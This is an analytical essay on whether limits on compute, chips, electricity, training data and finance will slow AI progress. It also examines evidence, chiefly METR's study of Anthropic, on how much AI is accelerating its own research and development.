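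Forecasts of a slowdown have also failed in other fields. Astral Codex Ten points to United Nations projections that repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off while actual rates kept falling, and to official energy forecasts that wrongly predicted, year after year, that solar installation would flatten. In both cases, forecasters knew that the trend had to level off eventually and guessed that it would happen soon.

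Forecasters do better when they can work out the limit directly. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people remain to infect, and an engineer could have calculated the top speed of a ramjet. Ge and colleagues accept that their case depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the field. Breakthroughs are harder to count in advance than chips, power stations, training data or investors' money. A forecaster who predicted a slowdown from a shortage of any of these could name its cause and roughly when it would happen.

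## Checking whether compute, power, data and money can keep growing

AI models have improved quickly partly because developers have put several times more computing power into them each year. Computing power can't keep growing at that rate for long in a world economy that grows by about 3% a year, so progress may slow even if nobody chooses to slow it. When that happens depends on which input runs short first.

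### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually attribute capability growth to training compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Halving the compute a model needs has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so researchers multiply compute by efficiency and call the result effective compute. Chips, power and money limit compute, while efficiency depends on people finding better methods.

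Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. Efficiency is much harder to measure because nobody observes it directly. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) takes the growth in METR's time horizon, subtracts the part that extra compute would explain, and attributes the rest to better methods. It estimates that efficiency grows about 3.5-fold a year, but with a 95% interval of 2-fold to 37-fold. Multiplying the two central estimates gives growth in effective compute of roughly 18-fold a year, with training compute contributing a little over half on a logarithmic scale.

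Some of the growth in compute came from longer training runs, which have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than nine months aren't worthwhile, and frontier runs should reach that length around 2027. Without this lengthening, compute would have grown about 3.6-fold a year instead of 5-fold. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* gets almost the same figure, 3.55-fold, by comparing the chips in the largest training systems of 2022 and 2026. Growth in training compute should therefore slow modestly soon, unless developers add chips faster to compensate.

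### Bigger projects take longer

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the best argument for a larger slowdown. Investors don't know what a thousand times more compute would earn, so they fund one increase in compute and see how much revenue the resulting products make before deciding on the next. Each increase also takes longer than the last because a bigger project needs things that nobody has built yet.

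| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

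Each tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait. When Epoch made the argument, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the longer waits delay that until about 2035.

Spending has since grown faster than the argument suggests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. The main reason is that investors paid for the next step without waiting for proof of returns, though builders can also beat the typical times, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Companies still have to wait for power plants and chip factories, and investors now stand to lose much more if returns disappoint.

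### Chips and memory

New AI computing capacity worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year over the same period. It could grow faster than the world supply because it started with a small share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

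If the two companies' compute keeps growing 4-fold a year and the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold, they will be using 80% of that stock between the end of 2028 and the middle of 2029. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does. To sustain 4-fold growth, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from about a trillion dollars. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

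Memory may run short sooner. A chip needs very fast memory beside its processor to run a large model, and this memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Supply has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, on an index that counts memory and the links between chips as well as raw speed, while raw compute rose 2.6-fold. But demand has probably grown faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world could serve grew 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand grew about 10-fold. The price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, which is consistent with a shortage. Developers have to divide their chips between paying users and training, so a shortage of memory or chips can slow the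 next model.

Other suppliers can ease the shortage of chips. Broadcom's shipments of Google's own AI chips doubled in one quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100s, the standard unit for comparing AI chips. A new factory ordered today would not start delivering chips until around 2031.

### Electricity

The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. For comparison, all the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts at the start of 2026, roughly twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

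If OpenAI has 12 gigawatts of power at the end of 2027 and then grows 2.5-fold a year, it would need 75 gigawatts by the end of 2029, about fifteen times what New York City uses. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so much of the capacity for 2029 would have to be under construction already. Electricity is therefore likely to limit growth in the last years of the decade, although individual sites can run late before then. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because of delayed "third party capacity deliveries", which could mean power, buildings or chips.

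More efficient chips ease the electricity limit a little. They let OpenAI increase its computing power fourfold while using three times as much electricity. Companies can also apply for permits before they have the money to build.

### Training data

The amount of data used in frontier training runs has grown about 2.6-fold a year since 2010, according to the count Hobbs and colleagues cite. The supply of text is growing much more slowly. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by half by 2030. If a training run used a tenth of those words, data use could keep growing 2.6-fold a year for less than two and a half years before a run needed all of them, and much of the web isn't worth training on.

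Data is the limit whose timing is least certain. Images, video and audio might triple the usable data, and reinforcement learning needs less human text because the model learns from its own attempts. *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training data will run short around the time that growth in compute slows, but OpenAI's pretraining results in 2026 showed no sign of a shortage.

### Money

Money looks the most strained of the four inputs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending at these four companies and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, and it did. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers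 Look for a Payoff* puts the five companies' spending at $230.4 billion, $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Microsoft was the only one of the five whose operations brought in enough cash to cover its capital spending.

Borrowing fills much of the gap. AI-related debt issuance passed $500 billion in 2026, according to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?*, a December article on the Hungarian business site vg.hu. The giant cloud companies issued $279 billion of it, more than 2.5 times their total for 2025. Lenders have also begun to distinguish more between borrowers. In three months the premium for credit risk rose by 1.78 percentage points at Oracle and by 5.57 at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. The article also cites a report that OpenAI could burn up to $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than earlier forecasts, on revenue of $35 billion.

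Optimists point to revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue tripled in the year to August 2026, to an annual rate of over $40 billion. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argued in August, based on Anthropic's building programme, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Customers also seem committed. None of the 180 technology executives at large American companies whom PYMNTS surveyed over the summer planned to cut their AI budgets.

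Investors have become more doubtful since then. The big technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one giant cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

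Even without a cut, growth will probably slow. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24) reports that Bank of America forecasts investment of up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That is at most 60% more than in 2026. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so 60% more money would buy about twice as much new capacity as the year before, compared with 2.5 times as much now. SpaceX, which owns xAI and is probably not in that total, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion to $278 billion. If it does, the multiple would be nearer 2.3. The industry will therefore probably reach its financial limit in 2027, though another year in which AI revenue triples could relax that limit.

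### Ord's argument about rising costs

More compute may also improve models less than it used to. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that developers can't afford to repeat the gains they have made since 2024. Those gains came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason for longer when they answer.

His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show how o1's score on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for answering, both on a logarithmic scale. Using 100 times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more compute for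 answering takes 10,000 times more compute for reinforcement learning.

Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Older studies suggest that a model needs to do about 1,000 times more reasoning to match such a step. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten, six instead of three, matching the step would take about a million times more of it.

Developers could make the first such increase because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in it raises total compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining amount. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount. A chart from xAI suggests that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase would require replacing each of the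 200,000 chips behind Grok 4 with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, and would use five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025, he expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. After that, developers would have to rely on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every use.

In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI accepts much of this but disputes how long the expense lasts. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed 43 million tokens to get about 27% right in April 2025. By December, a newer one needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Epoch very roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it costs $500 two years later. Epoch also considers the 10,000-fold figure shaky because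 it comes from slopes on a few charts, and in one comparison of training methods, a better method more than doubled the slope.

The falling cost of old abilities helps users, who can wait, but it is weak evidence of what the next ability will cost a developer. A more relevant reply from Redwood Research compares what AI agents cost with what people would cost for the same task, and finds that the ratio at each new model's 50% time horizon hasn't risen. Even with spending capped at one thirty-second of the human cost, the horizon doubles about every three months. Ord had read similar data as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

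Ord also assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's perplexity series shows it improving again in 2026, so developers have another way to turn compute into ability. His argument is still a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can keep producing the gains it did in 2024 and 2025. If it can't, time horizons might return to doubling every seven months, as they did before. *METR Time Horizons* points out that two years at the faster pace would still leave horizons about ten times longer than the old trend would have.

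### LeCun's objection to language models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong way to reach human-level intelligence, however much compute they get. He believes text contains too little of what a child learns by watching and touching things. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn an internal model of how the world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

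He has also argued that a language model's errors accumulate. If every token has an independent chance e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If e is 0.1%, this probability is 37% for 1,000 tokens and almost zero for 10,000. But reasoning models often write more than 10,000 tokens and still reach the right answer, because they can notice and correct their mistakes.

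METR's results allow a rough check of whether the error rate is constant. If it is, a model with a 50% horizon of 14 hours should succeed at 23% of 30-hour tasks, but the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 gives about 40%. The comparison is imperfect because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, which also flattens the curve.

Other evidence fits LeCun's view better. Hobbs and colleagues list continual learning, unfamiliar problems and physical tasks among the things people still do better, and they cite researchers who think that memorised knowledge hides weak reasoning, though others dispute this. In November 2026 the best models failed METR's open-ended tasks and did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee. LeCun's view predicts all of these weaknesses. Yet the same models do software tasks that take a skilled person a week, which few people who shared his view expected so soon.

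LeCun's objection includes no date for a slowdown. If he is right, models could keep improving on trend in coding and mathematics for years and still plateau well short of what a human employee can do. A planner who takes him seriously should therefore track performance on messy tasks more closely than the time horizon.

### What slower compute growth would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model that turns a forecast of compute into a forecast of time horizons. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which themselves need compute:

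dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas get to find. In this equation the growth rate of A soon settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If developers also keep dividing compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, it follows that:

growth of the time horizon = c × growth of compute

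where c is a constant and both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, because a shortage of chips slows the search for better methods as well as the training. Adding human researchers to the model hardly changes this, with a fall of about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues tested their forecasting model on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of AI models that each include several sizes trained by the same methods. The length of tasks the AI models could complete rose with compute much as predicted, with some levelling off at the largest sizes. The researchers then put OpenAI's 2025 spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, into the forecasting model. In the resulting forecast, AI can do tasks that take a person a month with 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% success, the delay is seven years. If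 the levelling off is real, the delays would be longer.

Those dates are already too late, because the model starts from a seven-month doubling time. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks of about 40 hours with 50% success. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach a month around the middle of 2027, before the slowdown in compute begins. The proportional rule is more useful than the dates. Under this rule, if developers' compute growth falls from 4-fold to 2.5-fold a year, the doubling time rises from four months to six. If growth falls to 2-fold, the doubling time rises to eight months, close to the pace before 2024. The rule leaves out any speed-up from AI doing research, and it extrapolates from only two families of models.

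### Why a later slowdown is more likely than a sudden stop

Much of the compute for 2027 is already under construction. The largest data centre in mid-2026, Colossus 2, had the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Google's Goodnight site to reach 2 million in October 2027 and Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. At that pace, the computing power of the largest data centre would double about every ten months, compared with every seven since 2024. Some sites will run late, and companies may still add others.

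Owners also have a strong financial reason to keep a finished site running. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so even an owner who regrets the investment loses less by selling computing time cheaply than by shutting down. When xAI had spare capacity in 2026, it rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

The world's total computing capacity would keep growing even if spending stopped rising. If the capacity added each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually, and spending then stays flat while chips improve by 30% a year, the total would still grow by about 80% in the first year and 60% in the second. If developers' compute grows as fast as the total, the proportional rule implies that time horizons would double about every ten months in the first year and every twelve months in the second.

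A financing shock could slow progress faster than these figures suggest. Lenders would probably cut off unfinished sites first, especially those of heavily indebted builders such as Oracle, which would reduce the compute available in 2028 and later. IT-Online's *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confindence* (2026) reports that Oracle owns several of the data centres planned for OpenAI and raised $43 billion of debt in its 2026 financial year. AI developers, however, might have to cut spending immediately. Only 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and the rest went on training, research and free users. A developer that could no longer raise money would keep its paid service running and cut its other uses of compute, so training runs could shrink within months even while data centres stayed busy.

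## Checking whether AI is speeding up its own development

Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, slower growth in compute means proportionally slower AI progress. The rule leaves out AI's own contribution to research, and models now do part of the work of building their successors. If they do enough of it, developers could match or exceed the present pace of progress with fewer new chips than the rule implies. Planners therefore need to know how much AI already speeds up AI research and whether that effect is likely to grow.

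### The feedback loop and its slowest step

A developer uses its best model for some of its research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results. The researchers find improvements sooner, so the next model arrives earlier or is more capable. That model can take on more of the research, which speeds up development again. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) that each round also leaves less time to check that a new model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

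In some economic models this loop compresses many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. The loop can start before full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, because a model that only helps researchers work faster already helps produce the next model sooner.

The work that AI doesn't speed up limits the gain. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work go ten times faster while the other 20 days stay as they were. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it goes about 3.6 times faster. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never go more than 5 times faster. In general, when AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s, the whole goes faster by a factor of

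1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law. It implies that AI has to speed up more than 90% of a project to make the whole project ten times faster, however quickly AI does its part. In AI research, the work that AI doesn't speed up includes waiting for training runs to finish, deciding which experiments should get the available chips, and working out whether a surprising result is real.

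The share of the work that AI speeds up, f, can grow, though. Each better model may take over tasks the last one couldn't do, and researchers can rearrange their work to do more of what AI speeds up. Amdahl's law therefore gives the limit only for a particular model and way of working, and both change every few months.

### When the loop would sustain itself

Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so even a large speed-up may fade. Whether it does depends on how quickly AI's help grows compared with the difficulty of new ideas. The equation behind Whitfill and colleagues' rule can show this if it includes research labour as well as compute:

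dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × L^λ × E^κ

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute for experiments and β is how much harder it gets to find new ideas. L is research labour, and λ and κ now measure how much extra labour and extra experiments help.

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Putting A in place of L gives:

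growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of research effort, so acceleration sustains itself only if this ratio is above one.

A shortage of compute for experiments can make progress gradually slow down instead of accelerating, even if every researcher is an AI. As an illustration, suppose that β = 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. If only labour matters (λ = 1), the next two doublings take 9.7 and 7.9 months. If labour and experiments matter equally (λ = κ = 0.5) and the supply of experimental compute is fixed, they take 13.8 and 15.8 months.

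How well labour can substitute for experiments matters just as much. With both exponents at 0.5, a hundred times more labour still makes discovery ten times faster. But if every idea needs a fixed number of large training runs, extra researchers soon have to wait for chips. Optimists reply that better researchers choose better experiments and test more ideas on small models. That works only to the extent that results from small models hold for large ones.

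Nobody knows the exponents well. Shah and colleagues thought published estimates of the returns to software research were close to the threshold, and theory alone isn't enough to tell which side the returns are on. METR published Cunningham and colleagues' *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* in its notes in July 2026, three weeks before its staff began work inside Anthropic. Such economic analysis is still useful alongside measurements from inside a company, which supply the numbers it needs.

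### Code counts and staff surveys

The AI labs' most quoted figures are about code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Tom's Hardware, which stresses that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited. Alphabet says that AI generates half of Google's new code. These percentages are a poor measure of the pace of research, because coding is only part of research and engineers may now have AI write programs that nobody would have bothered to write before.

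Anthropic also reported that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI agents began writing most of it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to use the figure to estimate the minimum gain. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output.

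A simple model of this kind raises 8 to the power of coding's share of research, so output rises 2.8-fold if coding is half of research and 2-fold if it is a third. The assumption about the code is the weak point, because people have less reason to keep programs short when writing them takes almost no effort. Kwa presents the conclusion as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree.

For a cleaner measure of one research skill, Anthropic asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is clearly useful work for an AI company, but it is about as well defined as research gets, because the model is given a program to improve and the result is measured by how fast it runs.

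In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the ratings came from its own models. thezvi reports that Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly come near full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation covers a longer period than the data and assumes that the last tasks to automate are no harder than the first.

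Anthropic's staff describe a far larger effect. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model in October 2026 estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this is twice the figure staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

People are bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In the spring of 2025, METR ran a randomized trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks from their own projects, with AI tools allowed on some tasks and forbidden on others. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* recounts that the programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. AI coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the gap between perceived and measured speed is a more lasting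 reason for caution.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence because of the small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Even honest respondents may not know what the question means. Someone who reports a 12-fold gain, for example, may be thinking only of the tasks they now hand to Claude. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines "4x" strictly, to mean that the company would do just as well without AI if its staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached this level with Mythos.

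### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence so far comes from METR staff, outsiders who saw Anthropic's internal data. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, they examined whether progress at Anthropic had sped up, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and what might stop it. They published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

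Anthropic showed them test scores for unreleased models, the compute it used for different kinds of training, and past efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning. They also saw figures for headcount, code volume and spending on AI agents, along with staff surveys and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

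The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also gave a looser estimate based on everything its staff saw. Most of the project's staff think Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR says the team disagreed considerably.

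METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic uses more compute every year, but it also did so before October 2025. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers this figure very uncertain. Staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and rarely contributes anything fully on its own, although there are signs that it soon will.

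METR also saw no evidence that a shortage of ideas, training compute, experimental compute or data would stop further progress within the next 12 months. It concluded that the risk of even faster acceleration was significant. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as new information came in, and says it isn't confident in the result.

### Reasons to doubt the figure

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid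 Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

METR's staff had at least started out sceptical. They thought a large acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on compute. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected only a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up in 2026. The redacted evidence persuaded sceptics, which counts in its favour, but outsiders can't tell whether it should have. METR says the material allowed several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than it should.

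Estimates from the public part of the evidence vary with how it is analysed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different reasonable choices, and falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from all developers. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic may have understated its earlier models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

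The index also consists of tasks that a computer can easily check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warns the acceleration might apply only to such tasks and not to "messy" ones that are harder to define. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can mark the answer, so a company could easily speed up on those tasks first. The acceleration could also be greater than the index shows. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index had sometimes understated the growth in AI's real-world effects.

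The LessWrong user nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation for the whole break. When OpenAI's models began improving faster in 2024, as reasoning models arrived, nobody credited AI doing research. nostalgebraist asks why the same change in training couldn't explain Anthropic's similar break a year later.

METR accepts that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. According to Rodriguez, METR answers the rest of the objection by arguing that a hiring spree, new data or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. This answer is less convincing because OpenAI's faster rate has lasted since 2024, so a change in training methods can evidently support a higher rate for two years.

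METR's explanation also requires the other causes to have faded as AI's contribution grew, at rates that happened to keep total progress fairly steady. That could easily have happened, particularly as the trend after the break is based on so few models. METR may also have seen data that rule out the rival explanation. But the public evidence that Anthropic sped up is much stronger than the public evidence that AI caused 80% of the speedup.

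The size of the models may explain another part of the acceleration. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-off jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the data quite well. A jump alone does not fit the data, so some acceleration remains even on this reading.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling a company's progress would require AI to make its researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a METR researcher but did not work on the study or see the redacted evidence.

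Suppose compute and better methods each normally contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must contribute three times as much as usual to double total progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, the speed of discovery rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times faster to double or triple it. Faster discovery also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore roughly estimates that researchers would by now need to work about 10 times faster.

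The answer varies greatly across METR's range of uncertainty. The table assumes that AI causes 80% of the extra progress and uses the same two equal splits as above. It doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find.

| Anthropic's progress compared with its old rate | With AI's contribution alone | Required speed-up in finding methods | Required speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5-fold | 2-fold |
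| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2-fold | 18-fold |

Cotra finds it striking that her 10-fold estimate is so close to the 12-fold gain in Anthropic's polls. The agreement adds little support for either figure, since METR considers the polls very weak evidence and Cotra's estimate could have been almost anywhere from 2-fold to 20-fold.

By Amdahl's law, a true 10-fold speed-up would require AI to speed up more than 90% of all research work. That is hard to reconcile with staff telling METR that AI works mainly as an assistant. They could both be true if assistants now help with nearly everything a researcher does. If not, either labour matters more than the model assumes, or AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The lower end of METR's range requires only a doubling of researchers' speed, which is much easier to believe and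 close to Kwa's minimum.

### Evidence that points to a smaller effect

Anthropic's own estimates were lower than METR's until November, but the difference is smaller than it looks. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version of the report was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

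In September, Anthropic still put the speed-up at "at least" 1.5-fold in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a release) for Claude Opus 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. All of these figures lie within METR's confidence interval. METR's study supersedes the September estimate because it uses later data, but it doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong in September. McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis of its speed within weeks.

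Naam's critique, by contrast, still stands after METR's study, because he measures how long a research task AI can complete inside OpenAI and Google, while METR measures how fast one company's models improve. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, AI can complete tasks that are only minutes long. Both can be right, because a researcher who hands over hundreds of 15-minute tasks a week may work much faster even though no model can carry out a project alone.

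Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published anything as detailed as OpenAI's figures, so his results can't rule out that progress at Anthropic doubled. They do count against the idea that full automation is close, because OpenAI's internal task horizon has been growing slowly. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR also counts against it, since designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research.

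OpenAI's account of its progress is also mixed. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced an "automated research intern" that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Help Net Security reported that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. These figures show how much AI can do with little help, but nobody has yet published a study of OpenAI like METR's, showing how much faster the whole company now moves.

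### A higher rate or a rising one

A planner needs to distinguish a rate of progress that has doubled once from one that keeps doubling. Suppose a company makes two years of progress a year, measured at its old pace. If that rate holds, it will make four years of progress in the next two years. If the rate climbs steadily and doubles every year, it will make nearly nine. For planning purposes, the first case is continued progress at a higher rate, and only the second is acceleration.

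The most alarming forecasts assume that the acceleration compounds. Cotra writes that if it does, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best people, within a year. thezvi likewise thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Much of their case rests on METR's failure to find a bottleneck.

The measured trend doesn't show compounding so far. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public data, which are sparse and noisy, Anthropic's progress has been roughly a straight line since the break. If staff reports are even half right, AI's help to researchers grew a great deal over the same months, but progress didn't speed up. One explanation, based on Cotra's reasoning, is that most of the extra help offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress could start to accelerate if models take over the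 remaining human work faster than ideas get harder to find. There have been too few models since October 2025 to reveal a slight acceleration.

The loop has also had plenty of chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic were both adding compute quickly. METR's finding about bottlenecks covers only the following 12 months, to the autumn of 2027, while the world's supply of AI chips would not limit the two companies until late 2028 or 2029. Nobody has observed how well AI-assisted research works when compute for experiments is growing slowly, which is when a planner would most want it to make up for the slower growth.

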